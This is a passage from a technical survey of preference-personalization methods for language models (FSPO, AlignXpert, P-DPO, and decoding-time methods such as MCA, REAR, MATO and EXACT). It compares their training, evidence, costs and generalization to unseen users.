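| MODPO | Weights | Reward models contribute to the loss | One per weighting |
| AMoPO, RACO | Weights | No reward model | One per weighting |

Controllable Preference Optimization comes close to eliminating the need for a reward model when users set target scores. One model follows all the targets and no reward model runs during training, but the method depends heavily on GPT-4's scores. In principle, people could provide those scores instead.

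For weights, nothing in the mathematics of DPO prevents the combination. Developers could draw a new weight vector for each batch, give it to the model as the condition, and use the same weights to combine the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, \mathcal{L}_i(\theta; w)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta; w)$ is the conditional DPO loss on the pairs for objective $i$, with $w$ as the condition. Both responses in a pair share the same weights, so the normalizing term in the DPO derivation still cancels. Chen and colleagues list COS-DPO (conditioned one-shot multi-objective fine-tuning, 2025) among methods that learn a single policy conditioned on weights or preferences, so the combination has probably been tried. However, the experiments on RACO, MAESTRO and LambdaMix don't include COS-DPO, so they don't show how well it works.

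Such a model would still treat weights as shares of the choices, without measuring how strongly people prefer one answer over another. It would also need a way to choose which weightings to train on. MAESTRO chooses them by scoring the policy's latest responses, which a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't allow. The DPO loss on held-out pairs might be a substitute, but it would measure how well the model ranks existing responses, not how good its own responses are.

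It is also unclear how much quality developers lose by giving up reward models. The RACO and MAESTRO experiments both used BeaverTails, but their results aren't comparable because the base models, scorers and competing methods were different. MAESTRO also trains on fresh responses while RACO uses a fixed dataset, so any difference would be hard to attribute to the reward model alone. Separate RACO runs are a reasonable choice for a developer who needs only two or three settings and has good human labels for each objective. But the strongest published results for offering users a continuous slider still come from models trained with reward models.

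## How does a model learn a person's preferences from a few of their choices?

Joel may not realize that he likes long answers that discuss emissions. Many people can describe only part of what they want from an assistant, but they can usually read two answers and pick one. If the model learns from these choices, users don't have to write a system message or set weights, but the model has to infer the preference behind the choices.

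FSPO puts a person's past choices into the prompt. AlignXpert can first turn those choices into a written list of preferences. Personalized DPO instead learns a set of numbers for each person.

### FSPO treats each user as a small learning task

FSPO (few-shot preference optimization), the method of Singh and colleagues, uses meta-learning, which means training a model on many small learning problems so that it can solve a new one from little data. Each user is one problem. The training data must show which choices came from the same person, but it doesn't need to say anything else about them. Each training step has four parts:

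1. The training program picks a user and draws a few of their preference pairs at random, usually four or eight.
2. It writes these pairs into the prompt and marks which response the user preferred. They form the condition $c$.
3. It adds the request $x$ from another of the user's pairs, which isn't among the examples.
4. A preference loss raises the probability of the response this user preferred to that request, relative to the one they rejected.

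The program later returns to the same user with a different set of examples, so the model can't rely on seeing a particular set.

The loss in the last step can be conditional DPO, but Singh and colleagues mainly use a close relative called IPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid c,x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid c,x)}$$

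The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap $h$ widens, while the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises on either side of it. With $\beta = 0.1$ that gap is 5, so training should multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 148.

A model can distinguish at most $2^8 = 256$ kinds of user from eight choices, each between two answers. In practice the number is lower if almost everyone prefers the same answer in some of the pairs, so it matters which example questions are used.

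### Describing the user before answering

FSPO has an optional step in which the model writes a description of the user from the examples, then answers the request using both the description and the examples. To teach the model this step, training has it write several descriptions of the same user and pairs them, marking the one closer in meaning to the user's true description as preferred. The model is then trained on these pairs with the same kind of preference loss. This requires a true description of every training user, which is easy to supply if the users are invented.

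Singh and colleagues give the example of an invented 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures and values long-term financial security. The model used her choices to describe her as thoughtful and nature-loving, and as caring more about human connection than about technology or material wealth. When she asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens, nature reserves and animal shelters. The researchers consider the description a good match, although it omits her love of travel and understates her interest in money. A real user could read the description and correct both points.

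### Synthetic users with varied but consistent tastes

Collecting many choices from each of thousands of real people is expensive, so Singh and colleagues invented their users. Their data contains about 1.4 million examples, including test examples, and covers three tasks: reviews of films and books, explanations for people with different levels of education, and general questions from 1,500 fictional people (called Roleplay).

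The responses must differ enough for users to disagree about which is better. When a language model answers the same question several times, the answers tend to make the same points. The researchers therefore had a model list different viewpoints on each Roleplay question and write a response from each. They also used several models. The average similarity between responses was 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.94 for ordinary sampling from one small model.

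Each user's choices must also be consistent. If a user's description includes nothing about food, the labeling model might choose vegan recipes for that user in one pair and steakhouses in another. In such cases, the researchers had GPT-4o choose a response at random and add a matching preference to the description, so that later labels could follow it. This step reduced the uncertainty in repeated labels for the same pair from about that of a two-to-one split to about that of a 97-to-3 split.

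### Tests with synthetic and real users

In the latest version of their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Singh and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They gave GPT-4o each user's true description and had it compare each method's answers with the original model's answers, which were generated without any information about the user. The table shows the Roleplay results.

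| Method | Information about the user | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted with examples | Past choices | 63.2% |
| Supervised training with examples | Past choices | 62.8% |
| IPO on pooled choices | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Eight past choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | Past choices | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the true description | True description | 90.9% |

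FSPO's 82.6% win rate is for users and questions that were both absent from training. Some of this success doesn't come from personalization, because a model trained with IPO on pooled choices won 72.4% of the time without any information about the user. FSPO won 65.7% of the time with one example, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, so it needed more than four examples to do better than the IPO model, which gave everyone the same answer.

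When FSPO first wrote a description of the user, it performed almost as well as the model that was given the true description. But testing on these synthetic users favours this approach. Unlike real people's choices, their labels all follow from a written description. The judge uses the same description, so a model that recovers it has almost solved the task.

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with 50 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Participants first chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as examples of their preferences. They then compared FSPO's answers with another model's on eleven new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model that had only supervised training on the synthetic data. The researchers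 matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so differences in these can't explain the result.

The human study didn't include IPO trained on pooled choices. In the synthetic test, IPO beat the original model by about as much as FSPO did in the human study. The human study therefore shows that people liked FSPO's answers, but it doesn't show how much their own choices contributed to that result. The paper's significance test also seems to treat every comparison as independent, although each person made several. Singh and colleagues call the study preliminary.

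A test on the PRISM dataset provides better evidence for personalization because it used real people's choices and compared FSPO with a model trained on pooled preferences. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the responses. Given a few of a person's choices as examples, FSPO identified the response that person preferred in 82.8% of new pairs. IPO, the model trained on pooled preferences, did so in 61.7% without examples. The test measured only how well FSPO ranked existing responses, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the answers FSPO wrote.

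### AlignX turns a history into explicit preferences

In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) introduced the AlignX dataset and AlignXpert, a model trained on it. They describe a user on 90 dimensions, each positive, negative or neutral. About half come from psychology, such as agreeableness and the need for autonomy. Another 43 are interests that people tag on social media, such as cars or cooking, and the rest are familiar qualities of responses, such as honesty and complexity.

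The dataset has 1.3 million examples, more than 90% of them from Reddit. The team built the Reddit examples as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, rated each comment on each dimension.
2. For each post, a program grouped comments with similar ratings, took two comments from different groups and labelled one as preferred.
3. The program searched other posts for comments with ratings similar to those of the preferred comment, and for pairs that differed in a similar way. It combined them into a history of up to 16 comments and 16 choices.
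4. The language model wrote a short description of someone who would prefer the chosen comment.

The "users" in AlignX are composites, despite the paper's title. Their histories combine comments from people who may have nothing else in common, and no one chose between the paired responses. The team acknowledges that the dataset is mainly a testbed. On a sample of 100 examples, human annotators agreed with the model's labels 84% of the time and with each other 91% of the time.

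AlignXpert comes in two versions, both trained from Llama 3.1 8B with conditional DPO. The direct version puts the history into the prompt, much as FSPO does. The other version first converts the history into a list of preferences. A language model marks each item in the history as positive, neutral or negative on every dimension. The program scores these marks as 1, 0.5 and 0, averages them for each dimension, and keeps the dimensions with a clearly high or low average. It writes these as a list such as "Low Agreeableness, Concise communication style". This version of AlignXpert receives only that list and the request.

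Suppose Joel has made two choices. Both show a taste for detail, which has an average score of 1, and one also shows concern for the environment, which has an average score of 0.75. If the upper threshold is 0.7, his list includes both preferences. If it is 0.8, the list includes only detail, and the answer to his gearbox question may leave out emissions.

The next table shows the main results on AlignX's own test set. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model favours the right response more strongly than the original Llama model does, so guessing would give 50%.

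| Information about the user | Direct version | Version with a preference list |
|---|---|---|
| Four comments | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| Four choices | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| A written description | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| All of these | 75.2% | 71.1% |

Both versions do well when given a written description of the person's preferences, but only slightly better than chance when given a history of their choices. When Li, Guan and colleagues replaced the inferred preference list with the correct one, accuracy rose to 91.4%. They conclude that inferring preferences is the main difficulty, since the model can follow them once it has them. This is probably right, but the test exaggerates the difference. The team derived both the correct lists and the written descriptions from the pair of responses that the model then had to rank, and a history of earlier choices can't reveal as much about that pair.

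In another experiment, the team tested how much the models used the history by reversing every choice in it and counting how often each model also reversed its ranking of the test pair. The version with a preference list did so in 51% of cases, the direct version in 37%, and general assistants without this training in 3% to 8%. Even the best version therefore kept its original ranking about half the time, although the reversed choices implied the opposite taste.

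Li, Guan and colleagues also report that AlignXpert adapts to unseen preferences. They tested this with two dimensions that AlignX doesn't include, humour (witty or serious) and pragmatism (practical or theoretical). But they first trained the models on 6,355 examples of these dimensions, so the preferences were absent only from AlignXpert's original training.

After the extra training, the direct version scored 53.6%, the version with a preference list scored 53.7%, and an ordinary Llama model with the same extra training scored 51.8%. This shows that AlignX training is a slightly better starting point for learning new preferences. It does not show that AlignXpert can follow a new kind of preference without examples of it in training.

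### Learning a set of vectors for each person

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces personalized DPO (P-DPO), which gives each person in the training data an embedding. The embedding is a short series of vectors (ten in the main experiments) that the model receives before the request as if they were words. Training adjusts these vectors together with the language model, so a person's choices gradually shape their embedding. The prompt can include a written description of the person, but it does not contain their past choices.

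In the simplest design, person $i$'s embedding is $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ is a generic embedding that everyone shares and $o_i$ is a personal offset. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, such as Llama 3 8B, an offset made of ten vectors takes 40,960 numbers per person. Another design stores less by mixing $K$ shared embeddings in different proportions for each person. With $K = 10$, each additional person needs only ten numbers.

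The loss uses every preference pair twice, once with the person's identity $u$ and once with a generic identity $u_0$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \sigma(g(u)) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(g(u_0))\big]$$

Here $g(u)$ is the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses when the model receives $u$'s embedding, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term teaches the model $u$'s preferences. The second trains the generic embedding on everyone's choices, so that the model can use it for people whose preferences it has no data on.

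An early test took ten people's comparisons of summaries and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries. Li, Zhou and colleagues present this as a success, because an empty summary is the best possible answer for someone who always prefers the shorter one. The result also shows how far the method can extrapolate from a simple pattern, since the training data contained no empty summaries. However, a real person who always chose the shorter summary would still want some text.

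The team trained P-DPO on PRISM using only choices made by people, without a learned scorer. GPT-4o then judged the results while playing the role of each user. P-DPO's answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, with ties counting as wins for both. Both models had trained with each person's demographic details and stated preferences in the input, so the main difference was the embeddings.

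Human judgements were closer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back two years after they had given their ratings, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each had four conversations with four anonymous models:

- the original Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM choices
- the same model after P-DPO, with the participant's own embedding but no written description
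- an untrained Llama model with information about the participant in its prompt.

After seeing one response from each model, participants preferred P-DPO's in 31.8% of cases, ordinary DPO's in 28.5%, the original model's in 22.0% and the prompted model's in 17.7%. When they preferred a response from one of the two DPO models, it was P-DPO's about 53% of the time. After the full conversations, participants rated P-DPO 5.8 points above the original model on a 100-point scale and ordinary DPO 4.3 points above it. The roughly 1.5-point difference between the two was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each first was not.

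Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied population's choices, and individual embeddings added little. Part of the benefit came from length, because participants tended to choose longer responses. First responses averaged 355 characters for both DPO models, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the prompted one. P-DPO still had a significant advantage over the original model after adjustment for length.

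Kirk and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o could stand in for the participants. Given a participant's profile and the same four conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o's overall ranking of the models was close to the participants', but it put ordinary DPO slightly ahead of P-DPO. Small differences between methods in tests with simulated users, including those for FSPO and the original P-DPO experiments, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

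Everyone in PRISM-X already had an embedding, but P-DPO has to start a new person with the generic one, which makes it behave much like ordinary DPO. If developers also trained it with written information about users, it can use a new person's description immediately. To learn from the person's choices, though, it needs further training. Developers could perhaps freeze the rest of the model and fit only the ten mixing proportions, which would take little compute, but they would still have to run a separate training job for each new user.

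### Data, correction and cost

| Method | What it needs from a new person | What the person can read | What it adds to each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | About eight choices | Their past choices | All the example pairs |
| FSPO with a description | About eight choices | Their past choices and a description | The example pairs and the description |
| AlignXpert with a preference list | A few comments or choices | The list | A few phrases |
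| P-DPO, embedding only | Choices and further training | Nothing useful | Ten vectors |

FSPO has the best evidence that it can learn a new person's preferences from very little data. AlignXpert accepts histories of any length, but its accuracy on AlignX was about 54% with two items and only 59% with 16 choices. It is harder to say how much data P-DPO needs. PRISM participants averaged about 18 rounds of choices each, and even with that much data, P-DPO did only slightly better than ordinary DPO.

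FSPO needs the most computation per request. If each example response has 250 words, about the length in the human study, eight pairs add roughly 4,000 words to every prompt. Singh and colleagues suggest that a stored description could reduce this computation, because it may be shorter than the examples and can be reused across requests. AlignXpert's list is a stored description of this kind. Converting a history of eight items into the list took 16 seconds, but the list doesn't depend on the request, so a service would repeat this only when the history changed. P-DPO adds almost no computation to each request, since most of its work happens in training.

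A written description is also the only one of these that a person can easily check. A person can remove an unrepresentative choice from their FSPO examples, but they can't see what the model inferred from the others. They can't read P-DPO's vectors at all. People do seem willing to edit text about themselves. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote two years earlier still applied, and 47% made changes, mostly small ones.

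The content of the description also matters. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different sources of personalization. Stated preferences and ratings of responses scored highest, while psychological characteristics were among the lowest. A list that describes Marta as having "Low Agreeableness" might therefore put her off even if it improves the answers she gets. "Prefers short answers about cost" would be easier for her to accept and correct.

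Summarizing also loses information. AlignXpert uses the same list for every request, so it can't represent a person who wants detail about cars but not about recipes. FSPO keeps the original choices in the prompt alongside the description, so the model could still learn that distinction from them.

A description may also be of little use to a model that hasn't learned to follow it. For half of the PRISM-X participants, the prompted model received a summary that GPT-4o had written from their profile, conversations and past choices. Its average rating was 59, about the same as the original model's without personalization, while P-DPO's was 65. The prompted models' shorter responses probably explain some of this difference. FSPO and AlignXpert train the model to use its descriptions, but their experiments didn't test whether answers improve when people can correct those descriptions.

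## Can a preference be applied during generation, with no further training?

FSPO and AlignXpert train a model to follow a user's preferences. Decoding-time methods instead leave the model frozen and adjust its output during generation, usually by increasing the preference's influence. They can handle a new preference without a new model, but most need more computation for every answer.

### Measuring a preference by what it changes

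The shared idea is to run the same model with and without the stated preference and compare the probabilities. For a candidate next word $v$, after the request $x$ and the text so far $y_{<t}$, the score is

$$d(v) = \log \pi(v \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is positive if the preference $c$ makes the word more probable. The score of a whole answer is the sum of its words' scores. This sum is DPO's implicit reward with $\beta = 1$, except that the model with the preference in its prompt replaces the trained policy, and the same model without the preference replaces the reference model.

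A method can steer the text by multiplying the score by a number $\lambda$:

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \propto \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda\, d(v)}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the preference has no effect. With $\lambda = 1$ the result is the same as putting the preference in the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the preference's effect.

Suppose Marta cares only about cost, and the model answering her has written "What matters most here is the". For simplicity, assume only three words can come next.

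| Next word | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 3$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost | 50.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 74.4% | 8.6% |
| environment | 49.9% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| afford | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 25.5% | 91.4% |

Doubling the preference's strength almost eliminates "environment", as Marta would want. But the preference also makes "afford" ten times more probable, compared with 1.8 times for "cost", even though "afford" makes no sense here. At $\lambda = 5$ the model would usually write "afford".

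The score also depends on what the model associates with the words of the preference. If it associates "cost" with repair bills but not fuel, a larger $\lambda$ strengthens that error too. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared the score with two judge models' ratings of responses that had to satisfy several preferences. The score identified the best-served and worst-served preferences with 76% to 83% accuracy, so it is informative but far from exact.

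### Contrasting two opposite prompts

Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, compare two opposite prompts. Their method, MCA (multi-objective contrastive alignment), uses an expert prompt $z^+$ that encourages an objective, such as harmlessness, and an adversarial prompt $z^-$ that discourages it. The prompts come from a three-step procedure:

1. The model writes several responses to each of a few requests, and a reward model scores them on the objective.
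2. The model writes more responses with the higher-scoring half as examples, then does the same with the lower-scoring half. The program keeps the best and worst responses and repeats this step.
3. A proprietary model such as GPT-4 reads the best and worst responses and writes one instruction that would encourage each kind.

During generation, the user's weights $w_i$ combine the contrasts for all objectives:

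$$p(v) \propto \sum_i w_i\, \frac{\pi(v \mid z_i^+, x, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid z_i^-, x, y_{<t})}$$

The model's ordinary probabilities don't appear in this formula, so it can make unsuitable words very likely. If the expert prompt produced the $\lambda = 1$ column above and the adversarial prompt the $\lambda = 0$ column, "afford" would have an 83% chance of being chosen. To prevent this, MCA considers only words whose probability under the expert prompt exceeds some fraction of the most probable word's. A fraction of 5% would remove "afford" and give "cost" a 91% chance.

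On HH-RLHF conversations, MCA raised the helpfulness score of Llama 2 7B from 0.47 to 1.03, while PPO training raised it to 2.68. The difference was greater on harmlessness, where MCA scored −0.03 and PPO scored 2.77. Phi-2, a smaller model, gained much less from PPO. On that model, MCA came close to PPO on helpfulness (1.76 against 1.85) and did better on harmlessness (−0.20 against −0.41). Adding MCA to the PPO-trained models usually improved their scores slightly.

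Changing the weights moved the frozen models along a well-spread range of trade-offs. When Fu and colleagues removed the adversarial prompts, the trade-offs became worse across the whole range. But MCA still needs a reward model to build the prompts for each new objective. Reward models also graded the results, so the prompts may partly exploit those models' quirks.

### Choosing among finished answers

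Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, apply the multiplier to whole answers. They split an answer's score into a part for the question and a part for the preference:

$$S(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid c, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The model writes 16 answers with the preference in its prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest $S$. Suppose one answer to Marta discusses only cost and has a log-probability of −60 without her preference and −52 with it. Another also discusses emissions, and its log-probabilities are −45 and −44. With $\lambda = 1$, the second answer wins, −44 to −52. With $\lambda = 20$, the default in these experiments, the first wins, 100 to −25.

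A multiplier of 20 would ruin the sentence in the word-by-word example, but here $\lambda$ affects only the choice between answers that the model wrote in the ordinary way. Still, as Zhang and colleagues increased $\lambda$, the chosen answers followed the preference better but became less helpful.

REAR can also guide a tree search, in which the model writes several candidates for each line and continues from the highest-scoring ones. The table compares both versions of REAR with other methods on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Linear Alignment (2024) and Amulet (2025) use the preference to change the probability of each word. Linear Alignment adjusts the probabilities once, while Amulet adjusts them repeatedly, 60 times in this test.

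| Method | PrefEval, stated preference | PrefEval, multiple choice | PrefEval, implied preference | Janus's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the prompt | 67.0 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 75.3 |
| Linear Alignment | 64.2 | 78.0 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Amulet | 68.5 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 75.4 |
| Best of 16, the model judges its own answers | 69.0 | 74.7 | 12.9 | 76.1 |
| Best of 16, REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 | 16.2 | 76.3 |
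| Tree search, REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 | 19.1 | 76.8 |

REAR helps most when the user has stated a preference and the model tends to neglect it. On Janus's benchmark, where a detailed system message comes directly before the request, REAR adds at most 1.5 points. A few of REAR's scores use a $\lambda$ chosen for the task, but this makes little difference. With the default $\lambda$, tree search scored 76.3 on stated preferences instead of 77.7.

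REAR, which uses no reward model, also chose better answers from 16 candidates than a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters did on three of four tasks. A reward model trained on varied individual preferences might have done better than the general-purpose one.

In the theory behind REAR, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's reward splits into a question part and a preference part, but they define the preference part as whatever remains after subtracting the question part. The split is therefore true by definition, and only experiments can show whether the preference part measures what users want. One experiment used maths problems, where answers are easy to check. Asking for a rigorous mathematician who double-checks results raised accuracy from 74.6% to 82.6%, while asking for a creative fiction writer barely changed it, at 74.8%. The content of the preference therefore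 matters, and the score doesn't just favour answers that are good in general.

Amplifying a preference helps little when the preference barely affects the model's output. With about 1,000 tokens of other conversation between the stated preference and the question, the score for prompting alone fell from 67.0 to 13.3. The score for REAR's tree search fell from 77.7 to 33.4, still well above prompting alone. At 16,000 tokens, prompting alone scored 4.0 and REAR's tree search scored 7.2.

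### A separate signal for each preference

REAR treats everything the user wants as a single preference. Joel wants a long answer and a discussion of emissions, and a combined score can't tell whether the model is neglecting one of them. MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, therefore scores each preference separately. It chooses each word in four steps:

1. The frozen model predicts the next word without any preferences, with all of them together, and with each one alone.
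2. The program adds up each preference's scores over the words written so far. Call this running total $R_k$.
3. It lowers the weights of preferences that are ahead and raises those of preferences that are behind:

$$w_k^* = \frac{w_k\, e^{-R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-R_j/\tau}}$$

4. It combines the predictions using the new weights. A series of small updates (80 in the experiments) then moves the result further from the model's ordinary predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from the combined ones.

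The user sets the original weights $w_k$, and $\tau$ controls how freely the program can depart from them. If Joel gives length and emissions 50% each, their running totals are 2 and 1, and $\tau = 1$, the new weights are 27% and 73%, so emissions will have more influence on the next words.

This correction can also work against the user. If Joel had chosen 80% for length and 20% for emissions, a lead of only 1.39 for length would bring the weights to 50% each. Such a lead might be common, because running totals can grow with the length of the answer. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that early imbalances can persist, and tried a moving average that gives recent words more influence. On 100 requests, it raised the average preference score from 2.76 to 2.88 out of 5.

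The main test used 945 requests from Janus's benchmark data, each with four equally weighted preferences. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table gives the average score and the score on the worst-served preference. OPAD (2025), another decoding-time method, uses one signal for all the preferences together.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, average | Qwen3 8B, worst | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, worst |
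|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 3.66 | 2.34 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| All preferences in one prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 | 3.07 | 2.00 |
| Linear Alignment | 4.19 | 3.31 | 2.78 | 2.11 |
| Amulet | 3.79 | 2.94 | 2.06 | 1.42 |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.39 | 2.99 | 1.88 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 2.25 |

For Qwen3 8B, putting the preferences in the prompt achieved 83% of MATO's improvement in the average score. MATO's lead over OPAD was tiny, and the two tied at 3.70 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. MATO led more clearly with the small Llama model and with longer lists of preferences. With ten preferences, MATO averaged 3.15, OPAD 2.99 and prompting 2.97, though all three scored above 4.3 with two preferences. Amulet did worse than prompting on every model, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its being designed for a single preference.

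MATO matters more when the preferences have unequal weights. In another experiment, the weight on helpfulness went from 100% to 0% in steps of 20 points, with the rest on humour. Writing these weights into one prompt produced good answers but a poorly spread set of trade-offs, so a user who changed the weights would not have got a matching change in the answer. OPAD had the same problem. MATO's trade-offs were considerably better than those of the other training-free methods. Methods that trained on the two objectives gave the smoothest range of trade-offs, though their answers generally scored lower.

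Luo and colleagues suggest that a single prompt makes it hard for the model to capture how important each objective is. This seems plausible, since ordinary assistant training does little to teach a model how an answer that is 60% humorous differs from one that is 80% humorous. The LambdaMix paper reports a similar weakness even in a model trained to read weights from its prompt. But the MATO result comes from one pair of objectives, scored by two reward models, and may not hold for others.

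### Asking the user first

All of these methods need someone to state the preference. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, use the log-probability difference to find a description from the user's past choices. They start with a list of 42 attributes, such as "concise", "empathetic" and "analytic". For each choice the user made between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the program looks for the set $A$ of three attributes that maximizes

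$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x, A) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, A)$$

The program chooses three attributes one at a time, always adding the one that helps most. This takes 123 trials, instead of the 11,480 needed to check every set of three. When the user makes a new request, the program finds their most similar earlier request and adds the three attributes chosen for that request to the prompt. The model then writes its response with no adjustment to its word probabilities.

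EXACT uses attributes from a similar request, so it can account for tastes that vary by topic. One person in the data preferred numbered steps in a lasagne recipe but flowing prose in advice on last-minute studying. EXACT can represent both preferences, which AlignXpert's single list cannot. But each set of attributes comes from very little evidence, often a single choice, and many of the 11,480 sets might explain that choice equally well.

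With Llama 3.1 8B, EXACT predicted 66.6% of people's held-out choices in PRISM, compared with 57.2% when the model had their past choices in its prompt. A reward model trained on each person's choices was 54.8% accurate, probably because about 16 choices are too few to train one. FSPO's accuracy on PRISM was much higher, but in a different test.

These results need a larger replication. Yu and colleagues drew three samples of ten PRISM users, with about four test choices per user. Accuracy on samples this small should vary by around seven points by chance, yet the paper reports that it varied by about one point or less. PRISM also contains several comparisons for the same request, and the researchers split each user's comparisons at random. Some test requests may therefore have also appeared in training, where EXACT could have fitted attributes to them.

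Gemini 3 Flash used each user's past choices to compare EXACT's summaries with those of the same model without personalization. It chose EXACT's in 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the model being personalized. USERALIGN has a new user compare a few responses and uses those choices to select an answer. Its developers ran a study with 960 participants. In the main experiments on MCA, REAR, MATO and EXACT, judge models or reward models, not people, rated the written answers.

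### Computation per answer against training saved

PAD (2025) also steers a frozen language model word by word, but gets its signal from a trained reward model. Luo and colleagues explain that this kind of steering applies the best-policy formula from DPO's derivation to one word at a time, using a weighted sum of the rewards for each preference. Replacing those rewards with log-probability differences removes the need for a reward model. PAD's reward model takes the preference as an input, so it can serve new preferences without further training. It can also learn from data what a preference means, whereas the log-probability difference can only amplify what the language model already associates with the words. The experiments on REAR and MATO don't include PAD, so they don't show how much this helps.

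EXACT adds the least time to each answer, since finding and adding the attributes took about 5% of the total response time. REAR is much slower. On a machine with eight GPUs, an ordinary answer took 0.2 seconds on average, while REAR took 2.8 seconds with best of 16 and 9.6 with tree search. Choosing the best of 16 with the external reward model took 4.7 seconds, so using REAR's own score saved time and avoided the need to train a reward model.

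Amulet took 18.3 seconds in the same test, 92 times as long as an ordinary answer. But Luo and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds per token for Amulet, about three times the 0.05 seconds for a trained model that writes normally. Zhang and colleagues ran Amulet with its developers' code and REAR with faster software, which probably explains much of the difference.

With two preferences, MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, or 0.12 when the model made its predictions in parallel. Rewards-in-Context took 3.4 hours to train and then 0.05 seconds per token. If both were measured on the same hardware, MATO's extra 0.11 seconds per token would add up to 3.4 hours after about 111,000 tokens, or 370 answers of 300 tokens each. For multi-objective reinforcement learning, which took 144 hours to train, the same calculation gives about 15,700 answers.

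Decoding-time methods therefore suit rare or constantly changing preferences, while a busy service with a few fixed objectives would soon recover the cost of training. Often neither is necessary. For two to four preferences, Luo and colleagues say that plain prompting may be the better choice when speed matters, because it took 0.06 seconds per token and scored almost as well as MATO, whose advantage became clear only with six or more preferences.

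## How well do these methods handle preferences and people not seen in training?

Researchers call preferences that training didn't cover "unseen", but the term includes tasks of very different difficulty. Once deployed, a model trained on cost and emissions may have to balance the two in a new way, meet a request for humour, or infer a stranger's tastes from a few choices. The table lists these cases roughly from easiest to hardest.

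| What is new | Example for a model trained on people like Marta and Joel | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| A weighting of known objectives | 70% cost and 30% emissions | MAESTRO, on eleven weightings after training on random ones |
| A combination of known values | A short verdict based on emissions | Janus, on 921 new system messages |
| A value on a known dimension | An answer of exactly one word | Janus in part, since its test messages also worded values in new ways |
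| A dimension | A witty answer | AlignXpert, on humour and pragmatism, but after training on 6,355 examples of them |
| A person | A stranger who has made eight choices | FSPO, on new synthetic users and 50 real people |
| A person unlike anyone in training | A stranger who cares about something no training user cared about | None designed to measure this |

Some tests don't compare seen with unseen preferences or people. Gallego tested his models on the twelve settings he had trained them on, and everyone who rated P-DPO in PRISM-X already had an embedding. REAR, MATO and EXACT train nothing, so every preference is new to them, and they rely on what the frozen model already associates with the words that describe it.

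The order is only approximate. A new person with common tastes may be easy to serve, and if a new person can describe an unusual taste, the model only has to follow a new value or dimension. New people are hardest to serve when the model must infer their preferences from their choices alone.

### New objectives described in words

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on objectives not seen in training. Its model, also called MetaAligner, takes a question, another model's answer and a list of objectives in words, and rewrites the answer to better meet those objectives. It needs only the text of the answer, so it also works with proprietary models.

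The training examples come from preference pairs with a separate label for each objective. Suppose labellers find Marta's verdict, A, more concise than Joel's discussion, B. They find B more informative, and they consider the two equally honest. This pair produces three training examples:

1. Given B and an instruction to make it better on conciseness, the model learns to write A.
2. Given A and an instruction to make it better on informativeness, it learns to write B.
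3. Given B and an instruction to keep it equal on honesty, it learns to write A.

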